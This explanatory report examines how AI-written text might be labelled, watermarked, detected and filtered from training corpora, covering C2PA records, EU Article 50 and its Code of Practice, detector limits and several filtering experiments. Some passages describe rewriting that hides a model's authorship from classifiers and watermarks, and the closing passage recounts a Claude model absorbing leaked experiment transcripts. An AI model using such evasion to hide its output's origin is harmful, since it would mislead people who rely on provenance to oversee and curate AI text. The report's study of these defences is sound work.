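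The company Encypher maintains software that embeds a provenance record in text as a string of invisible characters. Encypher, which sells related services, claims in its *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* that the characters persist when people copy and paste. That can be true only when they copy the end of the text, where the software puts the string.

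Editing is a bigger problem, because the hash covers the visible text and stops matching as soon as the guesthouse owner changes a word. A developer could still read the record and see that an AI service had signed it, but could no longer tell whether it belonged to this text, because anyone can paste the same invisible characters after their own words.

The string can also be longer than the text it describes. A 200-word paragraph has about 1,200 characters, and a signed record of 2,000 bytes would add 2,000 invisible characters. A developer's cleaning program might well remove these as junk before anyone checked for a signature. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another program that implements the method, the specification allows this only when no other way of embedding the record is feasible. The program also offers a check, not part of the standard, that rejects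 records damaged in transit.

Constable and Hadley object that the method uses valid characters in a way that violates Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They accept that it is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text. The committee had already reviewed a simpler proposal for two control characters that would mark text as AI-related. It broadly agreed with reviewers that such information belongs in markup, the formatting code around a text. Constable and Hadley suggest that the European Union's legal requirement to mark AI output may explain the urgency behind C2PA's scheme.

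Version 2.4 of the standard also has methods that use markup, and Encypher's software supports them. Source code and similar files can hold the record in a comment, and a web page can hold the record, or a link to it, in the page's code. The guesthouse's website could use the web page method without any invisible characters. A developer would then have to work from Common Crawl's full page records, not its plain-text files.

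These methods depend on the website as much as on the chatbot. The chatbot's operator can sign the answer, but the page the guesthouse owner publishes has a valid record only if her editing software keeps the old record, describes her changes and signs the result.

### Claimed and authenticated origin

A claimed origin is a statement, in the text or from its publisher, about where the text came from. The line "written by a local resident" at the end of the guesthouse page would be one. An authenticated origin comes with evidence that others can check and the publisher could not easily forge, such as the signature of a known company.

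In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) gives an unusually full account of how his own paper was written. He reports that GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, suggested structures and wrote portions of early drafts, and that he checked the literature, corrected errors and rewrote most sections. This account is far more informative than a label of "human" or "AI", but readers have no evidence for it beyond his own statement.

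Suppose he had used a writing program that signed a log of every edit. Readers could authenticate the log, but that would not prove how he wrote the paper. Someone can read a chatbot's answer on one screen and type it out on another, and the log will accurately record a person typing. As Schnell notes, a valid signature does not by itself establish that the recorded history is true or complete. C2PA similarly describes its standard as meant to show that a record belongs to a file and has not been tampered with; whether to believe the record depends on who signed it.

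Authentication therefore works better for AI text than for human text, which makes it less useful to developers who mainly want to find human writing. An AI company knows when its own model has produced a paragraph, so its signed statement saying so is good evidence. When a person signs a statement that no AI was involved, others have to trust it because they cannot check it from the record. A developer also cannot treat a missing record as evidence of human authorship, since the pasted Elmsby paragraph has no record either.

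A claimed origin can also influence a model even if nobody has authenticated it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how far models moved towards proposed answers to questions. In the arithmetic tests, the models stayed closer to their initial answers when a user stated a value than when a calculator or other tool reported the same value. The models were answering questions at the time, so the result does not show how a label would affect training, but it does suggest that a false statement of origin can have effects of its own.

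### The limit of guessing from the wording

A developer who has neither a watermark nor a signed record must use an AI-text detector. Its maximum accuracy depends on how often people and models write the same things. Schnell explains this limit by imagining a detector that has the exact probabilities of each possible text coming from a person and from a model.

Suppose there were only three possible texts about the Elmsby footbridge:

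| Text | Probability if a person writes | Probability if a model writes | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge rattles when you cross it." | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "The bridge is made of iron." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "The bridge is a charming local landmark." | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The best possible detector labels each text with its likelier source, so it is wrong whenever the less likely source wrote the text. If people and models write equal shares of the texts, its error rate is half the sum of the last column, or 35%.

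The distance between the two sets of probabilities is called the total variation, or TV. It is half the sum of the differences between them, here (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. Because each set of probabilities adds up to 1, the overlap in the last column is always 1 − TV, and so

lowest possible error = (1 − TV) / 2.

When TV is 0, people and models write identically, and a detector can do no better than chance. It can avoid all mistakes only if TV is 1, which means that no text could come from both a person and a model.

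The mix of texts also affects which detector makes the fewest errors. If models wrote only 24% of the texts, that detector would label all three texts human. It would be wrong 24% of the time and would find no AI text. A developer who wants to remove AI text would have to accept more errors overall, including the loss of some human writing.

Nobody can calculate the TV for real writing, so the formula does not give a figure for any actual detector, but it does explain why some texts are much harder to classify than others. A person and a chatbot might easily produce the same short sentence, but they are very unlikely to produce the same 200 words. Longer texts usually contain more evidence, so a detector can be very accurate on long, unedited passages and nearly useless on a caption. Editing can also make AI and human writing more similar. Schnell cites experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues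 (2025) in which paraphrasing made AI text substantially harder to detect.

Human writing also varies, so there is no single kind to compare a model's writing with. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average fell to 11.6%. The detectors were relying at least partly on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words.

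Those detectors are now old. Jiang and colleagues (2024) built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test, and reported near-perfect results with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. But a developer filtering the web also has to classify recipes, court rulings and forum posts, and detectors built for essays may not work as well on those.

A flag is also easy to misread, because its reliability depends on how common AI text is. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half the texts are AI-written, 95% of the flagged texts are AI-written. If only 1% are, the figure is about 16%. If a developer used this detector to filter web snapshots from early 2023 and from 2026, human writing would therefore make up a larger share of the pages discarded from 2023, when AI text was rarer.

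Watermarks and signatures are ways around the limit on telling machine text from human text. A watermark changes how the model writes, so that its text differs more from human text. A signed record gives the developer evidence of authorship that doesn't depend on the wording.

### Naming the model after a rewrite

Detectors can also try to identify which model wrote a text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested this on passages about financial risk written by seven models, including three versions of Qwen. He trained classifiers on the original passages, then had another model rewrite the passages in four ways: translating them into another language and back, paraphrasing them, changing their style to match companies' official filings, and trying to disguise their source. The table shows how often the classifiers named the right model.

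| Passages | Word-based classifier | Neural-network classifier | Character-based classifier also trained on such rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% | – |
| Translated and back | 96.7% | 78.7% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% | 99.8% |
| Style changed | 29.0% | 9.4% | 99.3% |
| Source disguised | 46.9% | 48.9% | 99.6% |

Guessing among seven models would be right about 14% of the time. The neural network did worse than that after the change of style.

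The last column suggests that the rewriting hid the traces the first two classifiers had learned but left others in place. When Armstrong left one type of rewriting out of the training, accuracy on that type still averaged 95.7%, though it fell to 83.4% for changes of style. These results are encouraging, but all four types were closely related, and a developer would not know which tools people had used to rewrite their text on the web.

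Armstrong also tested a classifier that could decline to name a source when it was unsure. It rarely settled on a single wrong name for paraphrases, but after the change of style it did so for 40.8% of the passages, and for 85.7% of the passages written by the worst-affected model. Because of such errors, someone fine-tuning a copy of Qwen could remove harmless text and keep text that Qwen had written.

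Telling AI passages from human ones was much easier. In Armstrong's test, the chance that the classifier would rate a randomly chosen AI passage as more machine-written than a randomly chosen human one stayed above 99.99% for every model and every type of rewriting. But all the human passages were paragraphs from American companies' annual reports, filed in 2019 or earlier, while the AI passages were summaries, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell summaries from extracts. The test also included no AI passages that a person had edited, like the chatbot's paragraph on the Elmsby page.

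## How much text will be labelled, and how accurately?

Since August 2026, European law has required companies to mark the text their AI systems generate, so a growing share of new AI text should carry a watermark. Most of the AI text already on the web has no such mark, and people can remove one by rewriting the text thoroughly. A watermark shows only that a model processed the text, and models also process many essays that people wrote themselves.

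### What European law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets separate duties for "providers", the companies that supply AI systems, and "deployers", who use them in their work. The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", which allows for the weaknesses of text watermarks.

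This duty began on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. The Hungarian news site Infostart reported in December that this transition had ended. Companies outside the EU also have to comply if people use their systems' output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026).

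Article 50 doesn't require providers to mark text when the system only helps with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. The European Commission also excludes source code, short strings of characters, and output that one machine sends to another without any person seeing it. Song and colleagues found that code models got worse when they trained on their own programs, but developers can't count on Article 50 marks to keep such programs out of a corpus.

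Deployers have a separate duty to visibly label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave the label off if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The guesthouse owner in Elmsby would probably not need a label. Her paragraph about an old footbridge probably doesn't count as a matter of public interest, and she read and edited it before putting it on her own website.

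The exception covers most journalism too. A newspaper can have a chatbot draft an article, have an editor check it, and publish it without a label. A developer therefore can't assume that a person wrote a text just because it has no visible label.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 does not prescribe a particular kind of mark. The details are in a voluntary compliance guide, published in June 2026, which the Commission has accepted as adequate. Companies that sign it can rely on its measures to show that they comply, while others must justify their own methods to the authorities.

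*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two layers of marking for most content, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A Word document, a PDF or an HTML file would need both. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer in a chat window, needs only the watermark, on the grounds that such text cannot carry metadata. C2PA's invisible characters can embed metadata in such text, but this method is fragile.

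Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, doesn't need a watermark. The 200-word Elmsby paragraph would be long enough to need one, but many product reviews and forum replies would not.

The Code also sets no minimum accuracy. Providers must test their marks on texts of different lengths and subjects, and after changes such as paraphrasing or translation into another language and back. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own tests, subject to review by the authorities. A developer cannot work out from these rules how many marked texts a detector would miss or how many human-written texts it would flag.

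The rules also don't guarantee that a developer will learn which model wrote a text, the information that would help most against subliminal learning. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to include the name of the AI system, the company and the time in the signed metadata, with the model's identifier and version number as optional additions. For a pasted chat answer, the developer would learn the model's name only if each model had a different watermark.

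### Who may use the detectors

Providers that sign the Code must offer a way to check for their marks, usually free of charge and open to the public. But they may limit checks for watermarks in free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, because these watermarks are less reliable and can give misleading results. Bontcheva and colleagues list regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and civil society groups among those experts. Their list, which is not exhaustive, does not mention companies that filter training data. The restriction is meant to end when better detectors become available.

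A developer with access would still need 20 billion checks to test a billion pages separately for the watermarks of 20 providers. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, and they can choose how. They could adopt a common access method that sends each query to the right detector, build a shared detector, or put a public "signpost" in the content to show which detector to use. A signpost would help a developer most, because the developer could skip the detectors for pages without one, but a signpost in plain text, like the watermark, would have to survive copying and editing.

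The Code was written for people who want to check a particular document. It encourages providers to limit how fast anyone can send queries, to protect the marks from attack. These limits would also slow down a developer with a billion pages to check.

### China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, do cover text. They require visible labels on the output of chatbots, writing tools and similar services, and hidden labels in file metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden label and tell readers what they find. A user can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record. Under these rules, the guesthouse owner's website might well carry a visible label, but the hidden one would be lost when she copied the paragraph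 out of its file. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. It requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them.

European rules for online platforms have a similar gap. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against deceptive synthetic media, but *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes this provision as covering images, audio and video. For labels on written text, a developer outside China will depend mainly on what AI companies do to comply with Article 50.

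### What the companies do

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section on marking, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and neither is xAI. All three still have to comply with Article 50 if people use their systems' output in the EU.

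Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its text watermark on a support page it updated on 11 August (The Indian Express, 2026). The company applies the watermark worldwide and in every product that uses a supported model, including on other companies' cloud services. A later version of the page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 supported models, many of them released before the law took effect. The watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

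Anthropic lets the kinds of organisation named in the Code use its text detector, along with selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output. It plans to widen access over time, but for now a rival that wanted to remove Claude's writing from its training corpus would fall into neither group. Anthropic could run the detector on its own corpus, and it has the most reason to, because traits pass most easily between copies of the same model. Marks that only their maker can read may therefore protect against subliminal learning better than against errors, which can come from any company's model.

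Google was using its SynthID watermark in Gemini before any law required one, and in 2024 it published the code for other developers to use. That year OpenAI said it had built an accurate text watermark but was still considering alternatives. The watermark withstood local changes but worked less well when someone translated the text or had another model reword it. OpenAI was also concerned that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Both companies have now signed the Code, which commits them to watermarking longer texts, but their signatures do not show what share of ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers carries a detectable mark.

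### AI text without a mark

The largest gap is text that people published before marking began. Suppose the share of AI pages keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year from Visokay and colleagues' figure of 24% in August 2026. Suppose also that the total number of pages stays the same and the existing AI pages stay online. The share would be about 27% in December 2026, when the transition ended, and 35% a year later. Only 23% of the AI pages (8 of the 35 points) would then date from after the transition.

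In the earlier hypothetical case, the developer received usable labels for 41% of AI texts. At the same rate, labels on those newer pages would let the developer identify about 9% of all the AI pages in the crawl. This rough calculation leaves out text that companies marked earlier, but it suggests that labels will take years to cover most of the AI text in a full crawl. They would be useful sooner to a developer who collected only new pages.

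Text from models that people run on their own computers may also go unlabelled. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, controls the program that adds the watermark and can leave it out. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage developers of such models to build the watermark into the model itself. They also ask companies to prohibit users from removing signed metadata, but ask open-source developers only to advise against it in their documentation.

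Rewriting removes many of the remaining marks. Infostart reports that the hidden pattern disappears completely after a little rewording, translation into another language and back, or a pass through a local open model. This probably overstates the effect of a little rewording, since Anthropic says that its mark may persist through some editing. But Anthropic also says that Claude's text can lose a detectable mark through heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation.

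### When a person and a model share the work

A watermark can also appear in text that a person wrote. Anthropic warns that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise, and that the result can carry the mark even if the ideas and wording came from someone else. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post objects that the watermark is the same whether a person typed a one-line prompt or spent months drafting, and that users can't turn it off on any Claude plan.

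The objection is strongest for redrafting and translation, if Claude's watermark works like the published designs. A model translating an essay chooses all the words, so the watermark should be about as strong as in text the model composed itself. It should be much fainter when the model only copies out the essay and corrects a few commas, because the original determines nearly every word, and the detector may miss it.

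Suppose a retired engineer in Elmsby reads the town's records, writes an essay with the correct date, 1847, and asks Claude to improve the English. The redrafted essay has a watermark. The guesthouse owner rewrites her paragraph by hand until its watermark is gone, but keeps the wrong date. A developer who removed all watermarked text would lose the correct date and keep the wrong one, even though both labels would be accurate about whether a model produced the final wording.

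According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the law requires providers to mark changes that go beyond standard editing, so they could leave a proofread essay unmarked. But watermarking everything a model writes is simpler for a company than deciding which requests count as proofreading.

Visible labels also fit poorly when a person and an AI have both worked on a text. The Code offers one icon for fully AI-generated content and another for AI-modified content. In the draft that Sekwenz analysed, the first was for content with no human contribution apart from the prompt, and the second was for existing human content that someone had partly altered with AI. The guesthouse paragraph, which a machine drafted and a person then edited, fits neither description well. The final Code dropped an earlier requirement to classify content as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted, so a deployer can also use a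 plain "AI" icon that does not distinguish between the two.

### Labels on discussion forums

Some websites have tried to record more than "human" or "AI". The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose AI-written text. Some authors disclosed AI use that the policy did not cover, such as help with research. Others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had substantially edited it.

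In July 2026 the forum replaced these declarations with automatic labels. It runs Pangram on each post and assigns one of four categories: no label, partly AI-written, mostly AI-written, or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators chose broad categories to avoid relying on precise scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled. An author who disagrees with a label can ask the moderators to review it.

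The moderators had found Pangram "remarkably accurate" when they used it to settle earlier cases, but Bontcheva and colleagues judged that detection without a mark was not yet mature enough to meet Article 50's requirements. Both judgements may be reasonable, because a forum with a few posts to review can correct mistakes by hand, which a legal requirement covering every kind of text cannot depend on. The forum also shows authors the label while a post is still a draft. This is fair to someone whose own writing gets flagged, but it lets an author reword AI text until the label disappears.

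Readers disagreed about whether the wording was the right thing to label. One commenter pointed out that one person could rely on a model's mistaken research and write it up in their own words, while another could check the research carefully and let a model draft the sentences. Only the second post would get a label. Another commenter replied that he wanted to know whose words he was reading, and that readers could judge the quality of an argument for themselves. A developer trying to preserve variety might agree with him, since wording becomes less varied when models write it. A developer worried about false claims has more reason to agree with the first commenter.

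LessWrong, a related forum, requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled sections of a post. A developer could then remove those sections and keep the human writing around them, if authors know and follow the rule and the section boundaries survive when a program extracts the text. While these sections were being designed, one commenter suggested a checkbox stating that the whole post was human-written, so that new users would be less likely to make a false claim by accident.

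### Machine text under human names

False labels can also come from the website itself, as happened at PhysicsForums, a science discussion site founded in 2001. Starting in March 2023, somebody added backdated AI-written posts to its archive under the names of existing members. One account had 74 posts when the Wayback Machine saved its profile in 2019, and later had 2,891. In one of these, dated 2007, the supposed member claimed to be a language model developed by OpenAI, which did not exist at the time.

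The site numbers its posts in sequence, so a new post with an old date has a much higher number than other posts from that time. After allowing for ordinary causes such as a merger with another forum, this mismatch points to about 115,000 backdated AI posts under the names of at least 110 accounts. These posts made up about 1.6% of the site's posts and 3% of its words. The founder said the backdated answers came from a failed internal test of a bot for unanswered questions. He described the accounts as test accounts, but at least some had belonged to real members who had written their own posts years earlier.

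The usernames and displayed dates on these posts are misleading. A developer who trusted them would take the posts for human writing from long before ChatGPT. Article 50's marking requirement could not have helped, because the posts predate it. The date an archive saved a page is harder to fake, because a crawl from 2019 cannot contain a post inserted in 2023, whatever date the website now shows.

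## What happens when developers filter training data by origin?

Filtering can remove most of the AI text from a training corpus, but nobody has shown that removing all of it produces the best model. The experiments are few and small, and in one, a weighted mixture of human and AI text gave better results than human text alone. Developers also deliberately train on AI text, and they do not always act on markers that other people put in documents.

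### How much AI text a filter leaves behind

Suppose AI text makes up a share s of the texts in a corpus. A filter catches a share r of the AI texts and wrongly removes a share f of the human ones. The AI share after filtering is

s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − f)].

The formula divides the amount of AI text that passes the filter by the total amount of text that passes. The table applies it to 10,000 pages, of which 3,500 are AI-written and 6,500 human-written. The starting share of 35% is Dolezal and colleagues' estimate for new websites in mid-2025. The other inputs are illustrative.

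| AI text caught (r) | Human text wrongly removed (f) | AI pages left | Human pages left | AI share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1,750 | 6,435 | 21.4% |
| 80% | 1% | 700 | 6,435 | 9.8% |
| 95% | 1% | 175 | 6,435 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 20% | 175 | 5,200 | 3.3% |

A filter that catches 80% of the AI text therefore reduces its share from 35% to about 10%, and one that catches half reduces it to about 21%. Either catch rate could be realistic, given Pangram's rates of 55% and 72% in the tests described earlier.

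The last two rows have almost the same AI share, but the last filter removes another 1,235 human pages. A developer who judged the filters only by AI share would hardly notice the loss.

The formula also counts every page equally, but if only three human-written pages give the right date for the Elmsby footbridge, removing one of them matters much more than removing one of a thousand pages about a famous bridge. Filters also don't make mistakes at random. They tend to miss AI text that somebody has reworded, such as the guesthouse page, and some older detectors often flagged the writing of people working in a second language as AI text.

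### Weighting texts by a detector's score

A developer can make a text less likely to enter the training set the more machine-like it looks, instead of accepting or rejecting each text outright. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested such a rule in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*.

The researchers first trained a detector on human writing and the output of 27 language models. Its accuracy, averaged over human and AI texts, was 94.8% on texts like those in its training set and 86.1% on four unfamiliar kinds of human text and the output of an unfamiliar model, GPT-4. If the detector made mistakes equally often on human and AI texts, a filter with the lower accuracy would reduce the AI share of a dataset from 35% to about 8% but also discard about 14% of the human writing.

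Drayson and colleagues used the detector's scores as follows:

1. The detector gives each text a score, q, between 0 and 1. A higher score means that a model is more likely to have written it.
2. The text receives a weight of (1 − q)^b, where b is at least 1. Dividing this by the sum of all the weights gives the chance of picking the text in any one draw.
3. A program draws texts at random according to these chances, and can draw the same text up to ten times. It continues until it has 1.5 times as many texts as the original pool.

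If b were 2, a text with a score of 0.1 would have a weight of 0.81, and a text with a score of 0.9 would have a weight of 0.01, so the program would pick the first text 81 times as often. The exponent b corrects for a bias in the detector, which was trained on a collection with only 29% human texts and so tended to give scores that were too high. The best threshold for separating human from AI text was a score of about 0.87 rather than 0.5.

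The researchers tested the rule on two small language models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and SmolLM2 with 360 million. They used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that Shumailov and colleagues had also used in their experiment. In each of nine rounds, the current model continued passages from the articles, and the next model trained on a mix of these continuations and the original text. The researchers compared the weighted selection with training on the whole mix and with an "Oracle", a perfect filter that removed all AI text.

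They defined collapse as doing worse than a model trained only on the human texts. When the mixture contained equal amounts of human and AI text, training on all of it made the models worse, and weighting prevented this. In three of the four comparisons at that mixture, weighting lowered the last model's perplexity by only 1.5% to 4.5%. In the fourth, where GPT-2 sampled freely from its own word probabilities, weighting lowered it by 25.7%.

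The weighted models also did better than the Oracle, which suggests that some AI text is worth keeping, though the amount of training may explain part of the difference. Removing the AI text from an equal mixture leaves half the pool, while the weighted method draws one and a half times as many texts as the pool contains. Unless the Oracle's training repeated the human texts, the weighted models trained on three times as many texts, many of them repeats of human writing. Repetition alone can help, as it did with the TinyStories collection. Still, simply removing all the AI text was not the best option in this experiment.

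A filter's value also depends on how much damage it can prevent. Drayson and colleagues measured this damage by training each model only on the previous model's continuations. SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 90.2 in nine rounds when it always chose the most probable next word, but only to 14.8 when it sampled freely. For GPT-2, however, free sampling gave the worst result of the four random methods, with perplexity rising from 29.3 to 58.6. A developer could not learn from an authorship label how a model had chosen its words, or whether those choices would hurt the particular model in training.

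Both models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers only fine-tuned them. A developer training a new model on a web crawl would face different kinds of text and output from a much wider range of AI models.

### Choosing which AI texts to keep

A developer who keeps some AI text has to choose which texts. Armstrong ran a retraining experiment to test whether information about a text's origin helps with this choice.

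He had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, write 160 passages about financial risk. He then used a selection rule to keep 80 of them, trained the model on those, and continued the process for three rounds. He compared two rules. The origin-based rule used a classifier to match each passage to one of seven models or one set of human writing, and kept the passages whose source the classifier was least certain about. The other rule ignored origin and kept the passages that were easiest for a smaller Qwen model to predict. He tested each rule in five separate runs.

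After every round, Armstrong measured the model's perplexity on 200 paragraphs that people had written before 2020. It rose by an average of 7.37 points per round under the origin rule, 7.54 under the predictability rule, and 7.39 with passages chosen at random.

The two rules produced similar results even though they shared only about 36 of their 80 passages, slightly fewer than the 40 expected from two random selections. Armstrong tested the difference between their results by considering all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five. About three-quarters of those divisions gave a difference at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.746), so chance could easily have produced it.

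The experiment does not test whether developers should remove AI text, because every passage was machine-written and the model had no human text to choose. The origin rule also relied on the classifier's uncertainty rather than a label. The classifier had no prior exposure to text from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its uncertainty may have been a poor indicator of where a passage came from.

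The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects reliably. If one rule had kept perplexity one point lower per round than the other, ten runs would have detected the difference less than half the time. An 80% chance of detection required a difference of about 1.5 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.79 to +1.27 points, so either rule could be somewhat better.

After the first round, models trained using the predictability rule had the lower perplexity in all five paired runs, but that advantage did not last through the later rounds. A researcher who stopped after one round would have recommended the predictability rule, so filtering experiments that train only one new model can mislead.

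### Screening a corpus without labels

Some developers have a large collection of text and no usable labels. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring whole collections, or large pieces of them called shards, instead of judging each document. Their method combines three statistics:

- Lexical diversity is the share of a text's words that are different from one another. It tends to fall when models train on generated text.
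- The second statistic is how steeply the frequency of word sequences falls from the commonest to the rarest. A steeper fall suggests that rare phrases have gone missing.
- The third is how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is. They usually disagree less about AI text than about human text.

The developer also needs a reference sample of text from before language models were common. The score is the distance between the new collection and that sample:

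distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here x is the list of the three statistics for the new collection, μ is their average in the reference sample, and Σ describes how much they normally vary and how closely they vary together. For a single statistic, the formula would give the number of standard deviations from the average. It also avoids counting the same deviation twice when two of the three statistics usually vary together.

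Human writing can be repetitive too, especially in contracts and medical notes. Myakala and colleagues first estimated their threshold from only 15 documents. They intended it to flag 5% of clean text, but it flagged 21.1% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. When they estimated it from a separate group of 100 documents, the false alarm rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six categories.

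That correction is useful, but it may work less well on real documents. Apart from the source code, the "human" samples came from templates, so they varied less than real contracts or encyclopedia articles do. The tests also left out deliberately simple prose and writing by second-language speakers, both of which may have low lexical diversity for reasons unrelated to AI.

The combined score has not yet outperformed its simplest component, lexical diversity. In a test of ranking collections by their share of contaminated text, lexical diversity alone had a correlation of 0.969 with the true share, compared with 0.930 for the combined score. The researchers contaminated the collections with repetitive sentences they had written themselves, which are unusually easy to detect by measuring vocabulary. Fluent AI writing would be a fairer test of the other two statistics.

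Myakala and colleagues then tested whether removing suspicious shards would improve a model. They invented eight facts about fictional things, added them to ordinary text, and mixed in contamination until it made up 70% of the collection. They removed different shares of the 37 shards, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest.

The contamination had not reduced the model's accuracy, so the filter had no loss to repair. Before any removal, the model recalled all eight facts when the contamination came from templates, and seven of the eight when a language model had written it. The collection was so small that the model saw the facts many times during training. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers removed up to 60% of the shards, but at 75% the filter had begun to remove the documents containing the facts. Six of these documents remained in one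 test and five in the other, and the model recalled six and five facts respectively.

The filter did visible harm in this test, while the contaminated text did not. The test is far too small to show how often this would happen in a real corpus, but the danger is clear when only one document in a collection mentions the Elmsby footbridge. A corpus-level score would work especially poorly in that case because it applies to a whole shard, so the guesthouse page with the wrong date would be kept or removed along with every other page in its shard.

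The method is also slow in its present form. Scoring a billion tokens with the three language models would take roughly five to ten months on one processor core. Faster hardware would greatly reduce this time, as would a quick first check that sent only doubtful shards to the language models. Myakala and colleagues estimate that such a check would save 62% of the work, but web corpora can run to trillions of tokens.

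### Synthetic text that developers choose and check

Removing all AI text from training data would conflict with how developers already build their models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists AI-generated text and images among the training data. The models that produced this material include large language models, speech-to-text models, and some unreleased Anthropic models.

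The same summary lists Common Crawl and pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected up to July 2026. It describes how Anthropic removes illegal content and respects site owners who refuse permission, but it doesn't mention removing AI-written web pages. The omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic leaves those pages in, because the summary's standard headings don't cover such a step. The summary is good evidence, however, that Anthropic doesn't exclude a text just because a machine wrote it.

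Such a rule would not distinguish transcribed human speech from text a model composed. If the retired engineer in Elmsby gave a talk on the town's records and a speech-to-text program transcribed it, a model would have produced every word of the transcript, though the words and the research would still be his.

Checking AI text can also make it more useful for training. A developer can have a model attempt a maths problem a hundred times and keep only the attempts, perhaps 30, that reach the known answer. Selecting by the known answer adds information that the model did not reliably have.

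Drayson and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues (2024) and Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on selected synthetic text performed about as well as models trained on the original human data. Myakala and colleagues cite Setlur and colleagues (2024) for a finding that even incorrect AI answers can improve training in mathematical reasoning if the developer knows which answers are incorrect, so in that case marking answers as incorrect is more useful than marking them as AI-generated.

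But the check has to test the right thing. Song and colleagues' code models still declined when the researchers kept only programs that compiled. Checking a paragraph of local history is harder still. A developer can't use a test suite to confirm when the Elmsby footbridge opened, so someone would have to look at the town's records.

People who favour removal can reasonably reply to much of this that a developer knows where its own synthetic text came from, so it can keep that text and still remove AI-written pages from its web crawl. Training on synthetic text that a developer has chosen and checked is therefore no reason to train on unchecked chatbot text from the web.

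Some of those web pages contain something useful that the developer doesn't already have, such as the engineer's essay that Claude redrafted. People also do some selection before they publish, since they are more likely to post an answer they like, but liking an answer is a poor check on its facts. The guesthouse owner chose her paragraph because it read well, and the wrong date didn't make it read any worse.

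For developers training a new model, giving less weight to AI-written pages that no one has checked seems better than excluding them all, especially on subjects with little other coverage. Stricter removal makes more sense for someone fine-tuning a copy of the model that wrote the text, because hidden traits pass most easily between copies of the same model. No experiment has yet compared these policies on a large model trained from scratch.

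### Do developers act on markers?

All these policies assume that developers pay attention to labels. Canary strings offer some evidence about whether they do. A canary string is a long, unique code that an author puts in a document to ask developers to leave the document out of training. A program can find it with an exact search, without a detector or a secret key. If developers ignore a marker this simple, authorship labels may not work much better.

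The use of canary strings began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, according to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. BIG-bench's creators wanted to measure what a model could do, not whether it had memorised the answers. Later tests had their own strings, and many also included the BIG-bench string so that a filter looking for it would find them too.

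Canary strings usually mark test material, regardless of who wrote it, but Anthropic began attaching them to AI text after an accident with Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company, as though the company had been involved in its training. Jones Foods came from an experiment in which researchers had given a model made-up instructions. About 150,000 public transcripts of that experiment had entered Claude Opus 4's training data without the instructions that explained the fiction, and the new model had learned to fill in the missing background.

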